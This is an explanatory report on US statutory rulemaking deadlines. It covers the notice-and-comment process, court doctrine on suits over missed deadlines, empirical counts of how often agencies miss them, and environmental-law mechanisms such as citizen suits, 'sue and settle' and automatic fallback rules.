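# Statutory rulemaking deadlines for fast-moving technologies and what happens when they are missed

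## How rulemaking deadlines work and what the law does when one is missed

A statutory deadline is a date, set in a law, by which a regulator must issue a rule or take some other action. Congress sets deadlines when it has decided that a subject needs regulating but has left the details to an agency. For instance, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which gave the Coast Guard one year to issue standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in tanks. Such a rule is legally binding on firms. If the deadline passes without a rule, the agency must still issue it, and firms may have nothing to comply with in the meantime.

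Most of the case law on missed deadlines is American, because Congress sets many of them and private parties sue over them. (The European Union has its own court action against an institution that fails to act.)

Legislators delegate rulemaking to agencies because the questions are technical and too numerous for any legislature to debate. *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, by the Congressional Research Service, gives examples ranging from when bridges open to how much arsenic is permissible. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year.

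The same reasoning is an argument against setting a deadline, because an agency that knows the subject usually also knows better how long the work will take. Congress sets no deadline for the great majority of rules, and adds one when it fears the agency will delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 report for legislators, lists the usual suspected causes of delay as capture by special interests, misplaced priorities and mismanagement. Delay can leave a known hazard in place, and it can also hurt regulated firms, which cannot plan around an unwritten rule. Yidi Wu points out in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) that Congress may also choose a very short deadline for political expediency, ignoring what the agency can practically do.

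### From statute to rule

The usual route is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress laid down in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (the APA). The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone who cares to write, answers them and issues a final rule. Presidents and later Congresses have added steps, so that a significant rule now goes roughly like this:

1. Staff gather evidence and draft the proposal, along with analyses of its costs, its paperwork and its effect on small businesses. This has no fixed length. Many months is normal, and on hard subjects it takes years. Sometimes the agency first publishes an advance notice, which puts questions to the public before there is a draft.
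2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit, reviews the draft. It has up to 90 days and can extend them.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and opens it for comment, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. Staff read the comments, answer the significant ones and revise the text. A contested rule needs the better part of a year here, or more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once received over 50,000 comments on regulating greenhouse gases.
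5. The White House office reviews the final draft, again for up to 90 days.
6. The agency publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a "major" rule, meaning one with a large economic effect.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 take 240 days at full length, not counting time for drafting or reading comments. Although the White House office often finishes early, an agency with six months to issue a significant rule cannot follow the ordinary procedure at its ordinary pace.

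Estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend on which rules are counted. The average is between one and two years, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 rules and found an average of about four years, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. GAO had picked major or otherwise significant rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment, and cautioned that the sample was not representative. Rules that begin with an advance notice also average over four years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), though it is unclear whether the notice slows the work or agencies just use it for harder rules. Workplace safety standards are the slowest, and GAO found in 2012 that they took more than seven years on average and up to 19, as reported in Safety and Health magazine's *Road to rulemaking*.

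Many statutory deadlines give agencies 12 to 24 months to issue a rule. That matches the average time for all rules, including routine ones, but the rules required by statutes on new technologies are seldom routine.

An agency short of time can sometimes issue a rule without first proposing it. Congress sometimes permits this in the statute. Otherwise the agency may claim "good cause", which the APA allows where the ordinary procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publish an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency seeks public comment. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116 major interim final rules that GAO reviewed from 2013 to early 2025. When the reason is a statutory deadline, they tend to claim that the ordinary procedure is impracticable. Courts do not accept a deadline as good cause on its own, although they have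 excused agencies where the date was very tight and the statute especially complicated. An agency that claims good cause because of a deadline therefore risks having a court strike down the rule after firms have begun to comply with it.

### Three clocks

A single statute may contain three dates that people often confuse. The rulemaking deadline binds only the agency. The compliance date is when firms must start obeying a duty. The preemption date is when federal law begins to displace state law.

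Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 January 2027. It gives an agency one year to write safety rules, requires firms to comply from 1 July 2028, and bars the states from enforcing their own safety laws from the day of enactment. The agency finishes two years late, on 1 January 2030. For the eighteen months before that, the compliance date has passed but no rules specify what firms must do. If the duty is self-executing, meaning that it binds from the statute's own text, firms must guess what satisfies it. If it is not, they have no obligation yet. The states have been unable to enforce their own safety laws for three years, with no federal rules in their place.

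Small changes in drafting reverse this. If the compliance date is set relative to the final rule (say, six months after it), each month of agency delay gives firms another month before they must comply. If preemption also waits for the final rule, state laws stay in force until then, and firms that dislike those laws have a reason to want the federal rule soon. Who gains from a missed deadline therefore depends largely on when compliance and preemption begin.

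Compliance dates can also slip. In the REAL ID Act of May 2005, Congress set minimum standards for drivers' licences and told federal agencies to stop accepting substandard ones after three years. By the end of 2022, the Department of Homeland Security had moved that date to May 2025, seventeen years after the original (Marisa Sylvester, *Compelling Compliance*, 2024).

### Suing over a missed date

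Under most statutes, nothing happens automatically when an agency misses a deadline, so someone has to sue to enforce it. The exception is a statute with a hammer, a clause that puts a fallback rule into force if the agency is late. Some environmental statutes have a citizen-suit clause that allows such suits. Elsewhere, plaintiffs use section 706(1) of the APA, under which a reviewing court "shall" compel "agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

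The Supreme Court set limits on that power in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A conservation group had sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The Bureau's general duty to keep land unimpaired did not meet this test because it left the Bureau to choose the means. A rule with a statutory deadline clearly meets it, and Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion gave missing such a deadline as an example of a failure to act. A court can order the agency to issue the rule but cannot dictate its content. Scalia illustrated this with a 1996 telecommunications statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write rules on interconnection.

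Whether a suit over delay succeeds depends largely on the verb in the statute. One appeals court rejected a suit over river herring because the statute said the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a fishery plan. Another suit failed, despite more than six years of delay, because Congress had required the agency to "review" its procedures but not to finish the review. The Congressional Research Service report describes both cases.

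The plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring the case. The APA lets people sue if agency action, or a failure to act, has wronged or adversely affected them. The Constitution, as the Supreme Court reads it, also requires a concrete injury of the plaintiff's own. A traveller who merely wants the extra security that REAL ID promised would have only a "generalized grievance", as Sylvester notes, whereas a firm that loses money because of the delay has a recognised injury, and a state may be able to sue over its own costs. Conservation groups do get into court over endangered species, but the easiest plaintiffs to find are businesses that want the rule. People whom a rule would protect from a danger that has not yet hurt anyone are in a much weaker position, and firms that profit from the delay have no reason to sue.

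When Congress has set no date, the agency must still act "within a reasonable time", and most courts judge that by six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears a large share of cases against agencies; lawyers call the case *TRAC*.) Paraphrased, the factors are:

1. A "rule of reason" must govern the time an agency takes.
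2. Any timetable that Congress supplied can give that rule its content.
3. Delay is less tolerable where health and welfare are at stake than where the matter is economic.
4. The court should consider what a speed-up would do to the agency's other, perhaps more important, work.
5. The court should weigh whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court need not find any impropriety in order to find the delay unreasonable.

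The judges conceded that this standard was "hardly ironclad" and sometimes vague. In *TRAC*, consumer groups wanted the FCC to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. Comments had closed at the end of 1979, and almost five years later the FCC had done nothing. The court kept the case open but issued no order, because the FCC now promised dates for its decisions.

Other agencies have fared worse. The same court ordered a proposed rule within 30 days after three years of delay on ethylene oxide, a gas that endangered workers and their children. When the FCC had failed for six years to explain the legal basis of some payment rules, the D.C. Circuit (2008) gave it six months to do so, refused any extension in advance, and said it would vacate the rules the day after the deadline. The ruling in *In re American Rivers* gave a federal energy regulator 45 days to answer a petition it had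 left unanswered for more than six years. Courts commonly step in somewhere past two or three years of delay, sooner where lives are at risk, but the outcome of any one case is hard to predict.

### When Congress has set a date

The appeals courts disagree about how much a hard deadline changes. The leading case for strict enforcement is the Tenth Circuit's *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999). The Fish and Wildlife Service had to designate critical habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow by 1 March 1995. It missed the deadline, and two environmental groups sued in 1997. Bruce Babbitt, the Secretary of the Interior, admitted the breach but said the Service had lacked the resources to comply. Congress had frozen spending on such work for about a year, and when the money returned, the Service had 243 proposed species listings waiting for a decision. The trial judge accepted this explanation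 and put the case on hold until October 1999.

The Tenth Circuit reversed, reading the two phrases in section 706(1) as covering two situations. When an agency has only a general duty to act promptly, the court must judge whether it has "unreasonably delayed". An agency that misses a fixed deadline has "unlawfully withheld" action, and the word "shall" leaves the court no discretion to excuse it. Lack of money was no defence at this stage, though the Secretary could try to prove impossibility if he later faced contempt proceedings for disobeying an order. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, takes the same view.

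Even so, the groups did not get the 30-day order they had asked for. The appeals court told the trial judge to order a rule "as soon as possible", after considering how much work remained. A strict court will always order the agency to act by a new deadline, but how much time it allows still depends on what the agency can do.

The D.C. Circuit weighs the six factors whether or not Congress set a date, and the standard example is *In re Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1991). In 1984 Congress had created a fast track for generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to approve or reject each application. Barr, a generic manufacturer, had 23 applications pending and asked the court to order prompt decisions. Barr calculated that the FDA had been averaging 336 days. The FDA put the average at 262 days but expected some of the pending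 applications to take between 389 and 669. A 1988 scandal in its generic drug division had forced out some staff and diverted others.

The FDA argued that the 180 days were only a kind of recommendation, because Congress had attached no consequence to missing them. The judges disagreed and found that the FDA had violated the statute, but they declined to order a remedy. Delay put health at stake, since poorer patients depend on cheap drugs, but the same was true of delays to every other firm's applications. With the same staff and budget, putting Barr "at the head of the queue" would move everyone else back one place and produce "no net gain". Whether the FDA needed more money was for Congress and the President to decide. The answer might have differed if the FDA had singled Barr out for bad treatment or shown utter indifference to the deadline. Barr did allege vindictiveness, but only in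 its reply brief, which was too late for the court to consider. The court dismissed the case and invited Barr to return if circumstances changed. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand that October without comment, as The Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs v. Sullivan* reported.

The strict reading looks stronger on the text. Sylvester objects that the balancing approach treats "withheld" and "delayed" as one category. The D.C. Circuit's defenders answer that section 702 of the APA preserves the courts' power to deny relief on equitable grounds. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Norton* and has not settled it.

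The reasoning in *Barr* also fits some deadlines better than others. It fits best where an agency handles a line of near-identical applications, because an order for one applicant only moves that applicant ahead of others. An order to write an overdue rule instead produces a new rule for everyone it covers. It still pulls staff away from other rules, though, and that factor nearly always favours the agency.

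Plaintiffs cannot simply choose a stricter court, because *TRAC* also established that when Congress has assigned review of an agency's final decisions to a particular appeals court, suits over delay belong there too. Many statutes name the D.C. Circuit.

### Why a late rule still counts

If nobody sues, or the court declines to act, the rule may arrive years late, but it is normally still valid. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had 120 days to decide whether a county in Washington State had misused federal job-training money, and took more than two years. The county argued that the Department had lost its power to act, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the deadline was meant to prompt the Secretary of Labor to act, and that where a milder remedy exists, such as a suit to compel action, courts should not assume Congress meant the official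 to lose that power. The Court allowed for an exception where a statute's purpose plainly requires a different result. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), it added that when Congress names no consequence for lateness, federal courts will not ordinarily invent one.

*Brock* concerned a decision about grant money, but the lower courts apply the same idea to rules. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed a snail, the Bruneau hot springsnail, as endangered after its 18-month limit had expired. The Ninth Circuit held that the missed deadline did not bar the listing, according to ELR's summary of *Idaho Farm Bureau Fed'n v. Babbitt* (1995). Wu compares barring a late rule to punishing someone who has put off an unwanted chore by forbidding them to do it. It would defeat the purpose of a deadline, because an industry that opposed a rule could block it just by stalling the agency past the date.

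### Three feared results and their signs

Critics of hard deadlines for new technologies fear, first, that a regulator will issue a rule before its evidence or procedure is complete. A rule may have been premature if, soon after publication, a court strikes it down or the agency reopens or substantially amends it. These events can have other causes, however. A court may find that Congress never gave the agency the power in question, or a new administration may reopen a sound rule because it dislikes the policy. The rule was more likely premature if the stated reason is a missing study, a skipped comment period or a serious objection left unanswered. A rule can also be both premature and late. In the springsnail case, the Service missed its deadline and still violated the APA by relying on a draft geological study that it had not made available to the public.

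The second fear, and the easiest to observe, is litigation over the delay itself. One sign is a suit or petition over the missed date, and a stronger one is a deadline set by a court order or court-approved settlement. The absence of such filings proves little, since it may mean only that nobody with standing wanted the rule.

The remaining fear is interim self-governance, in which firms' own standards, industry codes or voluntary commitments replace the missing rules. The sign of this is a published code that firms actually follow, often alongside a regulator's announcement that it will not enforce the statutory duty for a time. This sign is the hardest to interpret because firms write standards in fully regulated industries too. The two situations differ in whether anyone outside the firm can penalise it for departing from the code.

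## How often American agencies miss deadlines, and what deadlines do to rules

Court cases are a poor guide to how often agencies run late because they involve only the delays that somebody thought worth suing over. A few law professors and political scientists have instead counted missed deadlines, mostly using the Unified Agenda, a White House publication that comes out about twice a year. In it, agencies list the rules they are working on and note which ones have a legal deadline.

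According to *Ten Thousand Commandments* (2026), a yearly survey of regulation by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, the Agenda gives a cross-section of priorities from more than 60 departments, agencies and commissions. It covers rules in progress, rules finished or withdrawn in the previous six months or so, and rules more than a year off. Agencies write their own entries. If Congress orders a rule and the agency never starts on it, the rule may not appear at all, so counts based on the Agenda probably leave out some of the worst delays.

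### How many, and how late

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, gathered the first broad statistics on deadlines. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Congress tended to set deadlines for the more important rules, and most deadlines applied to a handful of agencies. On average, agencies finished 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days after it for "significant" actions. Wu still relied on these figures in 2025. Both averages exclude rules that agencies never finished, so the real delays were longer.

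Scott Atherley, then a doctoral student in political science, studied agencies' compliance using the Agendas covering 1995 to 2014. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, published his study, *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, in August 2015. He found more than 4,320 statutory deadlines at 58 agencies, 2,684 of which had enough information to judge whether they were met. Agencies met 47.4% of those 2,684 and missed just over 1,400. They met a slightly smaller share, 46%, of what Atherley calls direct mandates, where a new law orders a particular rule. The other deadlines mostly require an agency to review old rules at intervals or to answer petitions within a set time.

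Atherley's method was lenient towards the agencies. He counted an interim final rule as meeting a deadline for a final rule. If an entry gave only a month, he dated the agency's action to the 1st and the deadline to the 15th. Where he could, he also left out delays that a lawsuit had caused or Congress had approved. The larger uncertainty is the 1,600 or so deadlines he had to drop, mostly because they lacked dates or a clear required action. Nobody knows whether agencies met those more or less often than the ones he counted.

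Other counts differ. Wu reports that GAO examined the EPA's record under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Atherley cites two more counts, one by the liberal advocacy group Public Citizen and one by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Atherley | 2,684 deadlines at all agencies, 1995 to 2014 | 53% |
| GAO (2005) | 338 actions that the EPA owed under the 1990 amendments | 76% |
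| Public Citizen (2012) | 159 rules with deadlines in 2011 | 78% |
| American Action Forum (2012) | Deadlines in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law | 47% |

The counts differ partly because they cover different years. In Atherley's data, agencies met more than 70% of the deadlines due in 2000 but under 35% of those due in 2011, although the number of deadlines was almost the same (188 and 180). Many of the 2011 deadlines came from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which Congress had passed in 2010 with hundreds of complicated new requirements and ambitious dates. For a legislature about to order a batch of new rules on an unfamiliar subject, the 2011 rate is probably a better guide than the twenty-year average.

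Compliance also varies by agency. The EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines over the whole period and the Interior Department 63%. The Transportation Department, whose agencies regulate cars and drones, was one of five departments that met between 39% and 41%. An agency's rate can also fall sharply, as the EPA's did from 76% in 1996–2000 to under 29% in 2013–14.

The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015), the press release for the study, says two of the strongest reasons for the misses are that Congress sets unrealistic dates and that nothing happens to agencies that ignore them. The study is more cautious and says the causes are not entirely clear. Atherley does argue that Congress cannot be entirely to blame, because compliance has been much higher in some years than in others. That argument is weaker than it looks, since the rules also differed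 from year to year.

These counts stop in 2014. Wu's 2025 article contributes new legal research and no new tally of deadlines.

### Deadlines that courts set

Atherley also found just under 600 judicial deadlines in the same Agendas, and agencies met almost 80% of them. Comparing that rate with the overall rate for statutory deadlines exaggerates the gap, because more than 500 of the judicial deadlines fell on the EPA and the Interior Department, the two agencies with the best records on statutory deadlines. The EPA met 64.5% of its statutory deadlines and nearly 90% of its judicial ones. Interior met 63% of its statutory deadlines, and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had most of the department's judicial deadlines, met about 81% of its share. The gap is therefore nearer 20 points than 30. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had only 26 judicial deadlines and met 46%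 of them.

Part of what remains may reflect how courts choose the dates. A court usually sets its deadline after the agency has worked on the subject for years, and often after the two sides have negotiated a timetable. One of Atherley's examples is hexavalent chromium, a hazardous compound that workers inhale. A union and Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for a standard in 1993. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen and another union sued in 2002, and the court ordered the agency to proceed. The parties then agreed on a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by late February 2006, and the agency met both dates. Congress had set no deadline for this rule, but the case shows how an agency can meet dates it helped choose.

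Judges can also punish officials who disobey a court order, but a missed statutory deadline alone does not give them that power. Wu notes that judges rarely use it, although researchers have found four cases in which a judge briefly jailed a federal agency official.

### Whether a deadline produces a rule, and how much sooner

Gersen and O'Connell estimated that a deadline shortens a rulemaking by around 100 days on average, and by less at many agencies. That is a modest reduction, since agencies typically take 500 to 600 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one. It is also much smaller than the average overrun of 386 days.

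Agencies may never write some of the rules that Congress orders. In *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016), Yackee and Yackee examined all 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules, and looked for rules that cited each one. They found final rules for only 41% of the laws. The figure was 63% for the 72 laws that ordered a rule (with words such as "shall issue") and 36% for those that merely allowed one.

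Only 27 of the 390 laws had a deadline, and none before 1967 did. After adjusting for other features of the law and the politics of the time, Yackee and Yackee estimated that a deadline raised the chance of a final rule from about 39% to 60%. The estimate is shaky because there were so few cases. In two of their three main models the effect was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use, and in the third it was not significant even at 10%. The data are old and cover only one department. They also leave out rules that the department issued without first proposing them, which would understate the effect if deadlines make agencies more likely to skip the proposal.

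The same article has some evidence that a staff shortage alone does not explain Interior's inaction. A short-staffed agency should have put the mandatory rules first and dropped the optional ones, but Interior kept issuing optional rules every year while some mandatory ones sat untouched for 20 years or more. Yackee and Yackee also raise the less damning possibility that Congress no longer wanted a rule that an earlier Congress had ordered. An agency that misses such a deadline might be doing what current legislators prefer.

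A later rule-by-rule study, Lavertu and Yackee's *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (2014), examined federal rules that agencies proposed over a ten-year period. Proposals with a statutory deadline were more likely to become final, but they also overran the agency's published target date by more. Atherley cites this as evidence that deadlines increase delay. However, the study measured delay against the agency's forecast, and an agency with a statutory deadline has a strong reason to publish an optimistic one. The finding is therefore compatible with the 100-day saving, because a rule can be finished sooner than it would have been without a deadline and still be further behind its schedule.

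Bertelli and Doherty (2019) argue in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that which deadlines an agency meets depends on how its managers set priorities. An agency has more mandated rules than it can finish, so managers order the work by political feasibility and staff capacity. The study tested this account on every distinct rule with a statutory deadline in the Agendas from 1995 to 2012. If the account is right, two rules with the same legal deadline can have very different prospects, and a stricter deadline does little for a rule that lacks staff or political backing.

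Rachel Augustine Potter, of the University of Virginia, studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, some with deadlines and some without. She found that rules moved more slowly when the President, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency and perhaps punish it. The complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern. Some agencies that appear to be working carefully are waiting for more favorable political conditions.

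### Haste

Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies under a deadline were more likely to issue an interim final rule. Wu reports that courts have accepted deadlines of 49 and 60 days as justification for issuing one, but have rejected deadlines of 12, 14 and 18 months. An agency with a year to write a rule therefore cannot safely rely on its deadline to justify an interim final rule.

It also means that the number of deadlines met doesn't measure the quality of the rules. In Atherley's data, an interim final rule issued on the last permitted day counts as a success even if the agency skipped public comment to issue it.

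Measuring the quality of the analysis behind a rule is harder, and researchers have mostly used indirect measures. *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, a study by Porat, a master's student at George Washington University, compared 47 EPA rules that had judicial deadlines with 25 that had statutory ones. All 72 had large economic effects and were sent for White House review between 1995 and 2011. Porat reasoned that court deadlines are less flexible, so if time pressure reduces analysis, the effect should appear in the rules that had them.

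| Average per rule | Statutory deadline | Judicial deadline |
|---|---|---|
| White House review | 53 days | 30 days |
| Length of the published final rule | 89 pages | 71 pages |
| Time from proposal to final rule | 814 days | 506 days |

All three differences are in the direction Porat expected, but only the first is statistically significant. The rules varied widely in length and duration, and 25 is a small group. The shorter review is also hard to interpret, because an agency that has already missed a statutory date may have done much of the analysis before the court stepped in. Length is hard to interpret too, since a rule can be long because it is complicated or because it is badly written. Every rule in the sample had some kind of deadline, so the study cannot show what happens to rules without one.

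Some earlier work that Porat reviews measured quality more directly. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's regulatory impact analyses, the documents that set out a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The analyses were better when the agency had more time to write them and the White House had more time to review them. Patrick McLaughlin and Jerry Ellig found that rules with deadlines got shorter White House reviews. Art Fraas, who spent decades as a White House reviewer, recalled that his office could look only at the big issues when a court date was close. He also remarked that rules with judicial deadlines tended to be more complicated, so some of the hardest rules got the least time.

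According to *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, rules that agencies finalise more quickly appear more likely to be overturned when challenged in court. The speed in that study came from how agencies organised the work, with teams that included every relevant office from the start instead of passing drafts up a hierarchy, so the evidence about deadlines is indirect. The least favourable reading is that any shortcut, including one that management experts would recommend, makes a rule more vulnerable in court.

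### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Congress does not assign deadlines at random, which affects nearly every estimate above. If rules with deadlines take as long as rules without them, deadlines may do nothing, or Congress may give them to the hardest rules, which would otherwise have taken much longer. Gersen and O'Connell's finding that deadlines go to the more important rules makes the second explanation plausible. If it is correct, their 100-day estimate is too low. It would also be too low if Congress reserves deadlines for agencies it expects to delay.

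There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. In theory, Congress should delegate more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because lawmakers then worry less that the President will steer agencies away from what they wanted. But such periods always end, as MacDonald and McGrath (2019) point out in *A Race for the Regs*, and a later President with different aims may then use the delegated powers. That gives lawmakers a reason to set deadlines in those years, so that the rules are in place before control changes. If they do, the agency answers to a President who probably supports the law and would have wanted the rules quickly anyway. Researchers would then credit the deadline with some of the speed that was due to the President.

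Nobody knows which bias is larger. Researchers can adjust for observable factors such as the agency, the decade or the length of the statute, but the Agenda contains little information about how difficult a rule is. The same problem affects the evidence on haste, because complicated rules are more likely both to have thin analyses and to lose in court. A cleaner test needs many similar decisions made under the same deadline. The FDA's drug reviews come close, and according to Porat's summary of the research, deadlines made the agency more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected.

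The descriptive figures do not have this problem. Whatever the cause, a legislator who sets an ordinary deadline should expect about an even chance that the agency will miss it, and an overrun of a year or more would be normal.

### The case for deadlines and the case against

The argument for deadlines is that they give Congress some control over an agency after it has left the details of a rule to that agency. Gersen and O'Connell point out that Congress can then control only the method and the timing. A date is easy to write and check, and it can force a reluctant agency to act. It also gives outsiders something to enforce. Lawsuits over a fixed date survive preliminary objections more often, and agencies lose more of them. Legislators have little to gain from monitoring agencies themselves, and Atherley thinks a deadline works best when it lets interest groups do the monitoring for them.

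The main argument against deadlines is that the agency's staff and budget stay the same, so people move from rules without deadlines to rules with them, regardless of which matter more. A lawsuit can distort the work further. Alden Abbott argued in 1987 that an agency under a judicial deadline will concentrate on the issue the plaintiffs raised and neglect the rest of the rule. Courts normally let an agency decide how to spend its resources because it is presumed to know its field, but a deadline overrides that judgement with a date chosen by people who know less.

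Whether a deadline helps depends largely on how well the agency sets its own priorities. If the agency ranks its work by risk, ranking it by deadline instead is worse, and people will be hurt by the hazards it sets aside. But Potter's results suggest that agencies also time their rules to protect themselves, and careful ranking doesn't easily explain the mandates Interior neglected. Deadlines help most when an agency is able to do the work but reluctant to, but when it is willing and understaffed, they mainly take time away from other rules or from analysis.

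Wu reaches a similar view of penalties for lateness and suggests a reward instead. Congress would promise that courts will review a rule less strictly, or not at all, if the agency meets the deadline. At present, an agency that hurries gets no such allowance and takes the full risk of losing in court. Gersen and O'Connell wrote that some courts go easier on the substance of rules made under a deadline, but when Wu searched federal appeals decisions in March 2024, only two of 103 supported this.

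The obvious objection is that agencies would write worse rules without judicial review. Wu replies that White House review would remain, that Congress already limits judicial review in many other statutes, and that any harm from worse rules should be weighed against the harm from delay. Wu would not use the reward where Congress distrusts the agency, and considers it best suited to emergencies, when acting quickly matters more than acting perfectly. It is less suitable where the evidence is still coming in, because judicial review is one of the main ways to discover that a rule was premature.

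## Environmental law: deadline lawsuits and automatic fallback rules

Environmental law has the longest record of hard deadlines, and the early results were poor. In 1985 two Washington research groups, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute, reported that the EPA had met only about 14% of its statutory deadlines.

Legislators responded with more deadlines and more detailed orders. Air toxics, pollutants that can cause cancer and other serious illness, are a good example. A 1970 law left the EPA to decide which of them to regulate, and over the next twenty years it listed eight and set limits for seven. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and listed 189 pollutants itself. It told the EPA to limit them industry by industry, with the last limits due by November 2000. It also required existing plants to at least match the average of the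 cleanest 12% of their type, and new plants to at least match the single cleanest.

The new dates did not make the EPA punctual. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, compared the agency's forecasts for its Clean Air Act rules from October 1989 to October 1992 with the actual dates. The EPA missed 86% of its forecast dates for publishing proposals, by almost five months on average, and did about as badly on final rules. About 44% of the rules had a statutory deadline, and they slipped roughly as often as the rest. These findings do not prove Groseclose's conclusion that Congress cannot control the EPA's priorities by setting deadlines, because Groseclose, like Lavertu and Yackee, measured delay only against the agency's own forecasts.

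Later figures vary widely. According to a count cited by NCPA, a free-market think tank, 98% of the rules in three Clean Air Act programmes since 1993 were late, by an average of 2,072 days. Atherley's figure for the EPA is much better, but it covers all the agency's programmes, so the two are hard to compare.

### How a missed date becomes a court order

Almost anyone can sue the EPA over a missed deadline. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014) looked at nine main environmental statutes and found that seven have a citizen-suit clause covering overdue rules. The plaintiff first sends the EPA a notice naming the duty it missed, and can sue 60 days later.

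When the EPA is sued for missing a deadline, it rarely has a defence, because the statute sets the date and the agency has not issued the rule. Government lawyers told GAO that the only real dispute in many of these cases is over the new date. They often settle because a negotiated timetable is more likely to give the agency enough time than one set by a judge.

Settlements come in two forms. In a settlement agreement, the plaintiff puts the suit on hold and can revive it if the EPA misses the agreed date. In a consent decree, a judge turns the agreed dates into a court order and can hold the agency in contempt for ignoring them. The judge can also change the dates, and the two sides often agree to extensions.

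Deadline suits can start work that a statutory deadline alone did not. The EPA must review its national limits on six common pollutants, such as ozone and lead, every five years. An official told GAO that the agency did not do so on a regular cycle before 2003. Four deadline suits followed, two ending in settlements and two in court orders. By April 2012 the agency had reviewed the limits for all six pollutants, but by September 2014 it had missed the next review deadlines for two of them.

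### "Sue and settle"

Critics call this practice "sue and settle". Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in his opening remarks at a 2015 hearing, *Senate Hearing 114-80*, that Congress had meant well with citizen suits but that they now overwhelm the agencies. A more serious accusation is that the EPA welcomes some of the suits because they let it commit to rules it already wanted, in negotiations that exclude the firms and states that will bear the cost.

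Yeatman (2014), writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, is more concerned with who sets the EPA's priorities. He blames Congress for giving the agency far more deadlines than it has money to meet. He does not think lateness is necessarily a problem, because an agency that cannot do everything can still choose the most useful work. He objects that national environmental groups, which file nearly all the deadline suits, make that choice instead.

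GAO examined the 32 major rules that the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013. Nine of them, all Clean Air Act rules, followed seven settlements of deadline suits. The settlements set timetables for rules that Congress had already ordered, and none dictated what a rule would contain. Five of the seven left the EPA free to decide that no rule was needed. Since 1986 the Justice Department has had a policy against settlements that turn an agency's optional powers into duties, and officials could recall only one exception for the EPA. The EPA published each draft settlement for comment, as the Clean Air Act requires. It received between one and 19 comments on each of six settlements and none on the seventh, and the comments did not change its position.

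This is a good answer to the charge that plaintiffs write the rules, though less so to Yeatman, and GAO relied on the EPA to say which rules had followed a settlement. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air-toxics standards every eight years. By October 2014 it had completed 28 of these reviews, 27 of them after deadline suits, and another 57 were overdue. Most of the available staff were working through a 2011 settlement covering 27 overdue standards, and they could not meet its deadlines either. EPA officials told GAO that lawsuits affect the order of the rules but not which rules the agency issues. With 57 reviews overdue, however, the review of a standard that nobody sues over can wait many years.

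The critics also need to say what would have happened without the suits. The record before 2003 suggests that many of the reviews would never have happened. The money might have gone to more valuable work, but nobody has shown that it would have.

Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, issued a directive against "sue and settle" in 2017, and President Biden's administrator, Michael Regan, withdrew it in 2022.

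### Hammers

An automatic fallback rule, or hammer, takes effect without a lawsuit. An industry that would normally gain from delay also has to push the agency to finish, because the fallback is worse for it.

Congress used an automatic fallback rule in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which restricted the burial of untreated hazardous waste. The EPA had to set treatment standards for each type of waste, in batches, and firms could keep using landfills for waste that met them. If the EPA missed the deadline for one of the first batches of listed wastes, firms could still bury the waste if they certified that they had looked for a practical treatment and used a landfill with modern safeguards. But from 8 May 1990, any waste that still lacked a standard could no longer go into the ground, which would have left many manufacturers with no legal way to dispose of their waste.

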